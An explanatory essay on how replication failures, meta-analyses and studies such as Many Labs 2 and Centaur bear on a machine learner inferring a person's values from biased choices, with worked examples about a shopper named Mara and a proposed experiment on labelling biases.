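*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports 100 replications, which repeated earlier studies with new participants. The original studies had appeared in three leading psychology journals in 2008. The replication teams used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original authors to review their plans, and registered the plans publicly before starting.

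Of the original results, 97 were positive. If all 97 had been true and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have reached statistical significance, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, but only 35 did. The success rate was 50% in cognitive psychology and 25% in social psychology, and research on biases belongs partly to each field.

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Half of their replications had at least a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the published size, so bad luck can't explain most of the failures to replicate. Camerer and colleagues repeated economics experiments in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), and social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in a 2018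 paper. *Many Labs 2* (2018) tested 28 classic and recent findings on 125 samples from 36 countries and territories.

| Project | What the researchers repeated | Significant in the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 97 positive results in psychology | 36% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2016 | 18 laboratory experiments in economics | 61% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* | 62% |
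| *Many Labs 2* | 28 classic and recent findings | 54% |
| Tyner and colleagues | 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences | 49% (also 49% for psychology alone) |

The projects selected their studies differently, so the table can't be used to rank the fields. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%.

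For a learner, the size of an effect matters as much as its existence. The average correlation in the 2015 project fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications. In the 2026 project, the median fell from 0.25 to 0.10. In the keyboard example, a correction for anchoring was better than none only if it was less than twice as large as it should be. If published effects are typically two and a half times too large, a learner that corrects for them at full strength will often do worse than one that ignores them. (This is a rough comparison, since a correlation is not a weight in a formula, but for small effects the two shrink at about the same rate.)

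For about 10% of the papers in the 2026 project, the project found a significant effect in the opposite direction to the published one. Correcting for the published effect in those cases would move the inferred value the wrong way.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The new participants or setting may differ in a way that matters, and some decline was to be expected because the projects selected mostly positive results. A successful replication doesn't prove that the original interpretation was right either, because both studies may share the same flaw. Tyner and colleagues conclude that the problem is overconfidence in published claims, not unsuccessful replication itself.

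A learner could give some papers more credence than others. In the 2015 project, 63% of the findings with the strongest original evidence (p < 0.001) replicated, against 18% of those that had barely reached significance or just missed it. Surprising findings replicated less often than unsurprising ones. These clues are useful but imperfect, since more than a third of the findings with the strongest evidence failed to replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a programme of 865 researchers that included the 2026 replications and examined how well people and machines can predict which findings will replicate.

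### Which biases held up

A single replication is weak evidence about any particular bias. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 effects, each on up to 6,344 people in 36 samples, and ten replicated consistently. The study gives good estimates for several biases that a learner might want to encode, but ten out of 13 isn't a success rate for psychology as a whole, because the researchers chose some of the effects for being robust.

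The table gives the effects in units of d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups.

| Effect | What differed between the groups | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, four questions | A high or a low number before an estimate | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Retrospective gambler's fallacy | Imagining a roll of three sixes, or of two sixes and a three | 0.69 | 0.61 |
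| Gain and loss framing | Describing a health programme by lives saved or lives lost | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Sunk cost | Imagining a football ticket that was paid for, or free | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Imagined contact | Imagining a conversation with a Muslim stranger, or a walk | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Flag priming | Photographs with or without an American flag | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Currency priming | A faint picture of banknotes, or a blurred one | 0.80 | −0.02 |

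(The original figure for anchoring comes from a different design, so the increase doesn't show that the effect has grown.)

The last two effects did not replicate. In the original studies, people who had seen the flag gave more conservative answers, and people who had seen the banknotes expressed more support for the existing social system. The researchers who first reported the flag effect suggested that it might depend on how strongly people identified as American or how they saw the typical American's politics, but neither made a detectable difference. A learner that relied on the original papers would discount some of Mara's political views because she expressed them with a flag in the room. Priming was already the vaguest bias on Armstrong's list, and these two published examples of it seem to give a learner nothing to correct.

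These failures don't discredit everything psychologists call priming. Anchoring was among the strongest effects in the study, and one explanation of it is that a large number brings other large numbers to mind, which is a form of priming.

The effects that held up differ widely in size. If answers follow bell curves, a random person who saw the high anchor gives a higher estimate than a random person who saw the low one between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on the question. For the football ticket, the corresponding figure is 58%. Having paid makes people a little keener to sit through a freezing match, but if Mara goes, it is much more likely that she likes football than that the ticket price swayed her, so a learner should barely adjust for the payment.

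Replicating an effect also doesn't show whether it is a mistake. People who imagine seeing a man roll three sixes reliably guess that he had been rolling for longer than people who imagine two sixes and a three. This is a mistake if the dice are fair and the observer arrived at a random moment, because the roll is then unrelated to how long the man had been rolling. It is a sensible inference if the observer came over because of the three sixes. Repeating the study with more participants would confirm that people guess this way, but it wouldn't show which situation they had in mind.

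### Anchored estimates and anchored prices

Klein and colleagues asked anchoring questions about facts, such as the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. To infer values, a learner needs evidence about how anchors affect prices, and that evidence is weaker.

*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the 2003 procedure with ordinary goods and found very weak effects. It found none with lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the experiment with the unpleasant noise and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

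The difference between facts and prices makes sense if anchoring depends on uncertainty, as several theories of anchoring imply. Most people have almost no idea how many babies are born in a day, so any number is a useful hint. But they have bought plenty of ordinary goods, so they have some idea of what they would pay for them. Klein and colleagues found that anchoring was stronger in some samples than in others, and they suggest this may be because participants differed in how much they knew about Everest, Chicago or New York.

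The large values of d for factual questions don't make up for the missing evidence about prices, because d alone doesn't determine the weight w in the formula for anchoring. Suppose two groups see anchors of $10 and $90, and d is 1. If prices within each group have a standard deviation of $20, the group averages differ by $20, and w is 20/80 = 0.25. If the standard deviation is $40, w is 0.5. A learner therefore needs the original prices and anchors, which a summary of effect sizes usually leaves out.

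### Losses and delays

Prospect theory has a much better record. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave the gambles from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original pattern appeared on 94% of the questions, though often in a weaker form. This is strong evidence that people in many places answer such questions similarly, but the gambles were hypothetical.

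*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pools 607 estimates of the strength of loss aversion from 150 articles. On average, losses counted 1.955 times as much as equal gains, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The classic figure of 2.25 is therefore slightly too high.

Using 1.955 instead lowers the smallest prize Mara would accept, on a coin toss that could lose her $100, from $251 to about $214. But the narrow range around 1.955 is for the average, and a learner can infer little from it about how much individuals vary. If Mara's own figure were 1.3, she would accept a prize of about $135 or more. A learner that applied the average's range to Mara would treat her acceptance of a $150 prize as a mistake, when she might just mind losses less than most people do.

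Many economists measure present bias, the tendency to overweight what happens now, with a single factor that multiplies the value of everything in the future. A factor of 1 means no bias. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from 28 articles, all from experiments where people divide money or work between dates. The average was between 0.95 and 0.97, a small bias. Researchers had reported larger biases somewhat too often.

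The estimates depended mainly on whether people were dividing money or something else, although this difference weakened after a correction for selective reporting. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) studied both and found a factor of about 0.97 for money and 0.89 for tedious tasks. One likely reason is that people don't necessarily enjoy money on the day they receive it, whereas postponing a tedious task brings immediate relief. Dessert also brings immediate enjoyment, so a learner that used the figure from the money experiments would probably underestimate the bias at the canteen.

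Either figure is far too close to 1 to explain why Mara took the doughnut in the shop. The doughnut gives her 4 units of immediate pleasure and 6 units of later harm, so with a factor of 0.89 it is worth 4 − 0.89 × 6 ≈ −1.3, while the salad is worth 1. She prefers the doughnut only if the factor is below 0.5. A learner that assumed everyone had the average bias would therefore conclude that the doughnut does little or no later harm. Mara may be much more impatient than average, or the sight of the doughnut may tempt her in a way that experiments on dividing work between dates don't measure. The meta-analysis can't distinguish these explanations.

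### The studies that nobody published

Published averages are too high partly because journals prefer positive results. Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant. If the true effect is d = 0.2 and a researcher compares two groups of 20, chance alone makes the measured d vary by about 0.3, and the result is significant only if the measured d exceeds about 0.64. If journals accept only significant results, every published study with groups of this size that finds the effect in the right direction will exaggerate it more than threefold, and averaging many such studies will not remove the exaggeration.

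This problem led to a dispute about nudges, which are changes to how options are presented, such as making one the default. Many nudges are meant to exploit or counteract a bias, so their effects indicate how much biases matter outside the laboratory. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of d = 0.43, but noted signs of publication bias. In reply, Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a model of which results get published, and the estimate fell to d = 0.04.

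A correction like this depends on assumptions about studies nobody can see, and different assumptions give different answers. An average near zero could also include some nudges that work well and many that don't. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided such assumptions in *RCTs to Scale* by using complete records from two American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies. In 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the rate of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

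The government trials are better evidence than the journal studies because nobody selected them for their results. Nudges had an effect in these trials, but it was only about a sixth as large as the effect reported in journals. Selective publication seems to account for much of the gap. The rest may reflect differences in the nudges, since a reminder letter to a million households is a weaker intervention than a conversation in person.

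A learner that relied only on journal articles would greatly overestimate how much defaults typically influence people's choices. If Mara stayed with her employer's default pension, for instance, the learner would be too quick to conclude that she has no view about pensions.

### From the laboratory to Mara's life

Critics of research on biases have long suspected that people make these errors because little depends on the answers. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this for anchoring and other biases in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* with 1,236 students in Nairobi, some of whom could earn more than a month's income. The high stakes made the students take about 40% longer over their answers, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. So a learner can't assume that Mara is free of bias whenever a decision is important. However, the experiment raised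 only the reward for a single answer, while people can also sleep on many important decisions and ask a friend.

Culture made surprisingly little difference in the study by Klein and colleagues. Most of the variation in their results depended on which effect they were testing, with almost none explained by the sample. Whether a sample was American or foreign, or tested in a laboratory or online, explained at most about 2% of the variation in any effect. However, most of the samples came from rich Western countries, and many were made up of students. The results are a reason not to assume large cultural differences in these effects, but they are weak evidence about people in societies the study barely covered.

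People within a group may differ even where groups behave alike. It would be difficult for a learner to measure Mara's own biases in a laboratory and then apply them to her life. Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) summarise the reasons in their introduction to *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*. People's choices between money gambles correlate only weakly with their willingness to take common risks, and only modestly with other laboratory measures of risk-taking. Measures of patience are also only weakly linked to how people manage their health and finances.

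If the correlation between a laboratory score and a real habit is 0.2, the score explains 0.2², or 4%, of the variance in that habit between people. If the learner's uncertainty about Mara's habit had a standard deviation of 1, testing her would reduce it only to 0.98.

Some of these correlations may be weak only because the tests are noisy. If a person's score changes a great deal from one week to the next, it can't correlate strongly with anything, however closely the underlying trait is linked to their behaviour. Longer tests would reduce the noise, but the correlations would stay weak if people have no general attitude to risk and are cautious about some things and bold about others. Researchers disagree about whether individual scores for anchoring measure anything lasting.

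Real decisions also involve considerations that laboratory tasks leave out. Bhatia and colleagues collected over 100,000 dilemmas, mostly from an advice forum on Reddit, and used language models to identify what was at stake in each. Many set money or work against love, friendship or family. A gamble with two prizes and two probabilities involves no such conflict, so a formula fitted to gambles may give little guidance about someone deciding whether to leave a job to be near her parents.

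Some of their results are encouraging. When they combined these considerations with established models of decision making, they predicted people's choices in the dilemmas better than they could from demographics or personality. So psychology's formal models can be useful outside the laboratory if someone supplies the right considerations.

### Using the findings as a prior

A learner can account for these problems by treating each finding as a probability distribution over effect sizes instead of a fact. The distribution should centre on an effect smaller than the published one and be wide enough to cover the differences between people. For effects like flag priming, it should be concentrated near zero.

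The 2003 experiments suggested a weight of about 0.3 for the number that pulled Mara's price for the keyboard to $38. In the 2026 replications, the median effect in psychology fell from 0.29 to 0.11, so a simple correction is to multiply the published weight by about 0.4, which gives 0.12. Replications with prices also found weak effects, which supports reducing the weight.

Now suppose that 40% of people ignore the number, 30% give it a weight of 0.1, and 30% give it a weight of 0.3. These shares are invented, but they make the average weight 0.12. The third column of the table gives the value of the keyboard that each weight implies, using the earlier formula with an anchor of 80.

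| Weight w | Probability at first | Value of the keyboard to Mara | Probability after she refuses it at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $38.00 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 30% | $33.30 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 30% | $20.00 | 61% |

For simplicity, suppose her stated price alone doesn't change the probabilities. The average value is then about $31.20. A machine that could buy the keyboard for $30 would expect to gain $1.20, but it would have a 30% chance of losing $10. A machine that ignored anchoring would expect to gain $8, and one that was certain of w = 0.3 would refuse to buy. If the first machine could find out her anchoring weight before buying, it would avoid the possible loss and its expected gain would rise to about $4.20. It should therefore be willing to spend up to $3 on finding out, for example by showing her the keyboard again when no number is in sight.

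The last column shows how the learner can use a choice Mara makes to turn estimates about the population into an estimate for her. Suppose it sees her turn down the same keyboard in a shop at $30, and assumes she chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.2 per dollar. She would refuse about 17% of the time if the keyboard were worth $38 to her, 34% if it were worth $33.30, and 88% if it were worth $20. Multiplying these by the first probabilities and rescaling gives the last column. The average value falls to about $26, so the learner should no longer buy at $30.

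This update assumes that the number affected the price she named but not what she did in the shop. If it affected both, she would act in the shop as though the keyboard were worth $38, whatever her weight was. Her refusal would then be equally likely in all three rows, so the probabilities would not change.

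## How many findings are enough for a learner to fill in the rest

The table of weights for Mara's keyboard corrects one price for one bias. When she buys something, several effects are likely to act at once. A display draws her eye to one keyboard, a crossed-out price makes it look like a bargain, the website has already ticked the warranty box, and she is tired. A learner that has only a good formula for anchoring will mistake the influence of the other effects for evidence of her tastes.

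With about 200 catalogued biases, adding formulas one at a time would be laborious. The proposal would be much more practical if there were a *critical mass*, meaning enough encoded or labelled findings for a learner to interpret the remaining literature and behaviour correctly by itself. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, this critical mass exists and is small, so a few labels are enough for the learner to interpret a whole library.

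The term comes from nuclear physics, where each splitting atom has to set off at least one more for the reaction to sustain itself. A toy calculation carries the idea over. Suppose that each finding a learner understands allows it to understand r further findings on average. If it starts from 20 labelled findings and r is below 1, it ends up with

20 + 20r + 20r² + … = 20 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the total is 40, only twice the number of labels. With r = 0.9 it is 200, roughly the whole catalogue. If r stays at 1 or more, the learner stops only when it has nothing left to read. Nobody has measured r, and it probably falls as the learner uses up the easy findings.

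Mistakes accumulate along the same chain. If each step goes wrong 5% of the time and nothing corrects the errors later, an interpretation reached after ten steps is right only about 60% of the time. A learner could therefore interpret every paper in the library and still get many of them wrong.

### Choices that involve several biases

Without any such chain reaction, a learner can correct only for the effects that somebody has encoded. Suppose a choice involves several effects, and the learner has a correct formula for each of them with probability c, independently of the others. It has all the formulas it needs for a choice with five effects with probability c⁵. (This is also a toy calculation, and real effects won't be independent.)

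| Effects in the choice | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |

With five effects per choice, raising c from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the share of fully covered choices by less than five percentage points, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 increases the share by 33 points. Researchers who judged their progress by this share would see almost no improvement for a long time, then rapid improvement. This would look as if the findings had reached a critical mass that let the learner fill in the rest, even if it had inferred nothing beyond them.

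The probability c can differ from the share of the catalogue that researchers have encoded, because some biases turn up far more often than others. If the 20 most common biases accounted for 80% of the effects in real choices, encoding those 20, a tenth of the catalogue, would bring c to 0.8. But the choice of formalism may limit c. *What are biases, anyway?* warns that a formalism may be unable to express many kinds of bias. A learner whose formulas can only shift the value of an option cannot represent a feedback loop that changes what Mara wants. If its formalism could express 60% of the effects she meets, the learner could fully cover at most 8% of her choices that involve five effects, however many papers its programmers encoded.

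### When partial coverage is enough

Full coverage is a very strict standard, though. Suppose five effects each push a price up or down by $10, in independent directions. If the learner fails to correct n of them, the typical (root mean square) error in the value it infers is $10 × √n. That is $22 with no corrections, $14 with three and $10 with four. Every correction reduces the typical error, and there is no threshold number of corrections.

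Many decisions can also turn out well despite the remaining error. If a keyboard is worth $100 to Mara, a learner whose estimate is off by $10 will still buy it for her at $60. At $95 it will sometimes wrongly decline, but she then loses only $5 of value. For everyday purchases, this is a good reason to doubt that the learner needs a critical mass of findings.

The argument depends on the directions being independent, and people sometimes arrange for one distortion to offset another. Someone who knows that she overspends when she is tired may set herself a limit that is lower than she would otherwise think sensible. Suppose two effects have the same typical size σ, average out to zero, and have a correlation ρ. The average squared error is

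2σ²(1 + ρ) if the learner corrects neither

σ² if it corrects one of them

so correcting one makes things better only if ρ is above −0.5. The earlier case in which a high anchor exactly offset Mara's impatience to leave the shop is the extreme, with ρ = −1. A learner that discovered her tiredness but not her limit would take the price she paid, subtract the overspending, and conclude that she values things less than she does. Nor are people the only ones who arrange effects in combination. Shops choose their displays, defaults and crossed-out prices together, usually so that all of them push the same way. In that case ρ is positive, and correcting even one effect removes more than half of the squared error.

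### Two hundred biases, or far fewer

A list of 200 biases contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. If a laboratory tested every pair on 200 people, it would need nearly four million participants. Since the result can depend on which bias acts first, a laboratory that found that two biases combine would still have to establish their order.

Experimenters usually vary one factor at a time, so their studies reveal little about how two factors act together. Some research on anchoring is an exception. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports experiments that limited how far people could move from the anchor. In one of them, participants were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when 6 was the largest adjustment allowed than when they could adjust by up to 15. In another experiment, people adjusted less after considering whether the outcome would fall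 within a small distance of the anchor than after considering a larger distance. The paper suggests that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme.

The weight w in the anchoring formula therefore depends partly on a second effect. Suppose a shop lets Mara name her own price using an online slider that starts at $80. Moving down $20 takes her to the end of the slider if it stops at $60, but only a quarter of the way if it goes down to zero. She may well offer less with the longer slider, and a learner given only the starting price will attribute the difference to her tastes.

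Other results suggest that the catalogue is too long. One of its entries, the *fourfold pattern*, is that people tend to avoid risk when they will probably win or are unlikely to lose, and to seek it when they are unlikely to win or will probably lose. The same person may therefore buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* models this pattern as the result of starting from an anchor and adjusting. If that is right, anchoring and the fourfold pattern share a cause, though they look quite different, and a learner that understood the cause could cover both. The more such causes psychologists find, the fewer findings a learner needs. If 200 biases came from 20 mechanisms, there would be 190 pairs of mechanisms to study instead of 19,900 pairs of biases.

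When findings share a cause, encoding them separately can also make a learner correct for it twice. Suppose one process adds $5 to what Mara will pay for a lottery ticket, and two literatures have described it under different names. A learner with both formulas subtracts $10 and underestimates the ticket's value to Mara by $5, an error as large as if it had neither formula. Adding a correct finding can therefore make the inferred value less accurate, unless someone has worked out which findings describe the same process.

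It is hard to say how far the list would shrink, because one model of risky choice is not much evidence about 200 biases. A learner can use a theory that explains why several effects exist only if the theory also predicts their sizes. Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring, one of the most studied biases.

### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

In a comment on Armstrong's account of the two scenarios, Sammy Martin suggests comparing actions with approvals, which could be another way to reduce the number of labels.

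Let V be what an option is worth to Mara, b₁ the bias in what she does, and b₂ the bias in what she approves of. The learner sees V + b₁ and V + b₂. Subtracting the second from the first leaves b₁ − b₂, so if the two records differ, the learner can tell that at least one is biased without knowing what the option is worth. To recover V, the learner needs one more assumption, such as that b₂ is zero.

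That assumption could replace a lot of labels. Imagine that, of 200 biases, 120 affect only what people do, 30 affect only what they approve of and 50 affect both equally. The learner would notice 150 of them. If it trusted approvals whenever the two records differed, it would correct for 120 biases, make the wrong correction for 30 and overlook 50. One assumption would have done the work of 120 labels. But c would be only 0.6, so the learner would correctly handle all five effects in just 8% of five-effect choices. Labels for the 30 it got wrong would raise that to 24%. (The numbers are invented.)

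As a first experiment, Martin proposed inferring the same people's preferences in two ways and checking whether the resulting systems behave differently. One method would use what people do, as inverse reinforcement learning does, and the other would use what they say they prefer, as in the training of language models on comparisons. A "dual channel" learner could use any differences between the two. If the systems behave alike, both sources share the same biases, and comparing them would teach a learner little. Martin noted that earlier work had combined several sources of information to infer rewards more accurately, but as far as he knew, nobody had used disagreements between sources to find biases.

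The subtraction works only if V is the same in both records, and V can change for reasons other than bias. Armstrong points out that a preference for eating when hungry can equally be described as a preference for eating that depends on hunger. If Mara buys a sandwich before lunch and disapproves of the purchase after lunch, her appetite has changed, and neither record has to be biased. A learner that treated every such difference as a bias would infer many biases that don't exist. Martin accepted a version of this limit, since he claimed only that the comparison is informative as long as preferences and beliefs don't vary more than biases do between the two records.

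### Which examples, and how different they are

The number of labels doesn't show how much a learner can infer from each one. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong describes his work on extending a concept sensibly to situations unlike those in which it was defined. He thinks that the worse a system extrapolates, the more training data it needs from people. If it extrapolated superbly, which he doesn't expect, pointing vaguely at good outcomes would be enough. Since the data will never be perfect, some extrapolation will always be necessary.

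His simplest example is a set of pictures in which one digit sits above another. The programmers label a zero above a zero as "zero" and a one above a one as "one". People see two features in each picture, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program can find hundreds, such as the upper left curve of the top zero, and any of them would predict every label correctly. More pictures of the same kind would never reveal which feature the programmers meant. But pictures with a zero above a one, even without labels, show that the two digits can differ, so the label might depend on either one.

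The unread part of the psychological literature could serve the same purpose. Suppose a learner can't yet tell whether all outside influences on the price of chocolate are biases, or only those that people would disown. From a study of rude vendors, it can see that the two rules can give different answers, even if nobody has labelled the result, and so it knows what to ask about. The learner can use the literature this way without trusting any of its claims about rationality.

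The number of labels a learner needs could be very small or practically infinite, depending on which ones it gets. Suppose 20 rules fit every label so far. If they all produce the same label for experiments on random numbers and prices, a thousand more of those experiments would rule out none of them. One label for a case on which the rules split evenly would rule out ten. Five well-chosen labels could leave only one rule, since 2⁵ = 32 is more than 20.

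The labels in psychology papers are a rather poor selection by this standard. Almost every paper on cognitive bias reports a controlled experiment that shifted people's answers, and calls the shift a bias. A learner could easily conclude that any shift produced by changing one detail is a bias. The interview also covers a similar mistake in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a program had to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, so programs generally learned to go right, and they ignored the coin when somebody moved it. A learner studying bias would need examples where changing one detail reveals a preference, such as people paying more for chocolate that tastes better. Psychologists seldom publish these because nobody doubts them.

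Well-chosen labels also help only if the right rule is among the 20. The halving calculation assumes that it is, which is uncertain for biases if they don't form a single kind. Armstrong considers including the right rule the larger problem. He thinks most of the problem is solved once a system has both the right interpretation and a wrong one under consideration, and he regards asking a person to choose between them as a stopgap for current systems.

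A learner that can't eliminate the wrong rules might still act sensibly by compromising between them. One method that Armstrong mentions is to add up the logarithms of an option's value under each interpretation, which favours options that none of them rates very badly. Say that one interpretation of Mara's choices gives fruit 9, yoghurt 6 and cake 1, and the other gives cake 9, yoghurt 6 and fruit 1. The sums are

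ln 9 + ln 1 ≈ 2.2 for fruit, and the same for cake

ln 6 + ln 6 ≈ 3.6 for yoghurt

so the machine serves yoghurt, which is a decent dessert on either view. A learner that had gathered too few findings to settle the matter could be useful all the same.

Armstrong's interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that two interpretations might be exact opposites, in which case no option is good under both. Armstrong agreed that compromise doesn't work there. He would set aside an interpretation in which someone's values reverse for no reason, just as scientists ignore the hypothesis that a law of nature will reverse next Tuesday. That seems reasonable for values that reverse on a certain date. It is a weaker reason to exclude the interpretation of Mara that reverses both her planner and her rewards, because those are reversed from the start. Excluding that interpretation requires a normative assumption,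 though a very short one that nearly everybody would accept.

Armstrong thinks that how much information this requires is "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one". He had no theorem showing either that extrapolating human values must succeed or that it must fail. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) likewise argues, more generally, that only experiments on people can resolve uncertainties about human rationality and bias.

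### Have language models already read enough?

Language models are trained on a great deal of psychology, along with novels, advice columns and arguments about whether somebody was being unreasonable. If text alone were sufficient, their training data might already contain enough findings for them to fill in the rest.

An early test had mixed results. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large set of people's choices between gambles. When the models predicted or simulated those choices, they stayed too close to expected value, which means multiplying each prize by its probability and choosing the gamble with the larger total. They did this even though their training data presumably described the many ways people depart from that rule.

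Such a model would misread Mara if she took a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a learner that expected her to choose the option with the higher average payoff would look for a special reason, perhaps that she needs $40 today. Someone who knew how commonly people prefer a sure thing would infer much less from her choice.

In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues found that what the models inferred about people from their choices correlated highly with what human judges inferred. People also tend to assume that others are rational when they interpret their behaviour. The models had apparently learned how people think others decide, which differs from how people actually decide. We would expect this from models that learn mostly from text, since people write down their explanations of each other far more often than they record their choices.

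Developers have since replaced all of those models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The judge that Horter and colleagues used in 2026 to detect biased comparisons is more recent, but it was a small model. It was reliable on 21 of 29 kinds of bias. Counting those as covered gives c = 0.72, and c⁵ is about 20%. The judge also needed labelled examples to correct its verdicts on some kinds, so what it had learned from text evidently did not remove the need for labels. A larger model might have learned enough to do without separate examples of each bias.

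### A model that predicts people well

Training on choices instead of text can remove the excess rationality. Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). More than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices in these experiments.

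Centaur was better than the original model at predicting the choices of people outside its training data. In nearly every experiment, it also beat the specialised models psychologists had built for that kind of task. It still did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, or gave it a kind of task it had not been trained on.

Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) reports that it could recall far longer strings of digits than any person can. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) removed the instructions from some of the tasks or replaced them with misleading ones, and found that Centaur often still predicted the participants' answers fairly well. It may rely partly on patterns in the sequence of answers, which a person who had not read the instructions could also spot.

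The second criticism matters more here. With a trustworthy simulator, researchers could study how biases combine by testing all 19,900 pairs, with and without each influence, and would not need to recruit participants. But the simulator's predictions would have to change correctly when the description of the situation changes. If a model still predicts the same answers after the description is removed, its success on recorded experiments is weak evidence about combinations that nobody has tested.

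Even a flawless simulator would not solve the main problem, because it would amount to a complete policy, which the impossibility theorem already assumes. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the practical version of this, in which algorithms predict one thing while their designers hope to learn another. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers want to know what users like, and people click without thinking. A program that automates a radiologist's work predicts the diagnosis she would give on the spot, when she may be tired, but the hospital wants the one she would give on reflection. In both cases, someone has to infer from behaviour a state of mind that the data do not record.

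The best possible predictor would give the same 90% probability that Mara chooses cake at the counter whether she was giving in to temptation or enjoying what she likes best. A network can even get better at predicting choices while getting worse at inferring values, as happened with one of the networks that Shah and colleagues trained in 2019.

Prediction is still relevant, however. *Conditional revealed preference* argues that a claim about what someone really values should predict what she would do in substantially different situations, for instance if she had other information or expected other people to behave differently. A good simulator could generate such predictions. If Mara would stop taking cake as soon as the canteen moved it to the back of the counter, then the display affects her choice, which rules out some explanations. It still doesn't establish whether the display tempts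 her away from what she wants or reminds her of what she wants.

Neither Centaur's success nor its critics' results show whether it has reached a critical mass of findings, because neither set of tests required it to separate a preference from an error.

### An experiment that would test the separation

*Three anchorings* provides a template for such a test. It describes three sales of chocolate, which involve a random number, a rude vendor and a disgusting taste. Armstrong thinks a machine could begin to learn human preferences once it can tell these cases apart. The prices alone should not be enough to distinguish them, as with the model agent in *Anchoring vs taste*.

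Researchers could extend this to, say, 40 kinds of influence, with ten new experiments on each. They would choose goods and amounts so that every kind of influence moved the average price by about the same proportion. The learner would receive the procedure and the prices, but no discussion of the results. The experiments would have to be new because a model that had read about anchoring could recognise a published experiment and repeat its conclusion.

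The test would also have to prevent a model from succeeding by recognising words. For each case, the researchers would write a second version that used nearly the same words but should get the opposite verdict. For example, a buyer who responds to the number on a card is biased if the number came from a spinning wheel, but is using evidence if it came from a dealer who had examined the goods. A model that had only learned to write "bias" after "number" would get exactly half of these cases right.

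The verdicts should come from someone other than the experimenters. They could come from participants, who would learn how the influence affected people's prices and then have a chance to revise their own, with real money at stake. If nearly all of them remove the effect of the wheel and keep the effect of the taste, the learner has to match those answers. They will probably split over the rude vendor. If 60% keep their lower price, the right answer is 60%, and a learner should lose points for a confident verdict either way. Some participants may revise only because they think the experimenter expects them to, so a second group should hear a description that doesn't hint at a mistake.

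This makes the normative assumption that people's informed second thoughts count for more than the prices they first gave. Savage's second thoughts about the Allais paradox show that this is disputable. The experiment tests whether a learner given a few of the assumption's consequences can work out the others, but it cannot validate the assumption itself.

To look for a critical mass, the researchers would label some kinds of influence, giving the learner 0, 5, 20, 80 and then 200 labels, and measure its accuracy on the kinds they had not labelled.

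| Result on the unlabelled kinds | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stays near chance while it rises on the labelled kinds | The learner is memorising a list, and every bias needs its own labels |
| Accuracy climbs steeply after a certain number of labels and stays high | There is a critical mass for experiments of this sort, near that number |
| Accuracy is high with no labels at all | The model acquired the distinction from its reading |
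| Accuracy is high, except on the twins with opposite verdicts | The model recognises the vocabulary of bias research |

*Humans interpreting humans* argues that people's models of each other are all very similar, which is a reason to expect one of the two encouraging results. If so, a learner that had found this shared model would not need to encounter each bias separately, because one model would produce all the verdicts. In the pessimistic scenario, racial bias and anchoring have little in common, and we would expect the result in the first row. The result could also fall in between, such as a jump for biases in prices and none for prejudice.

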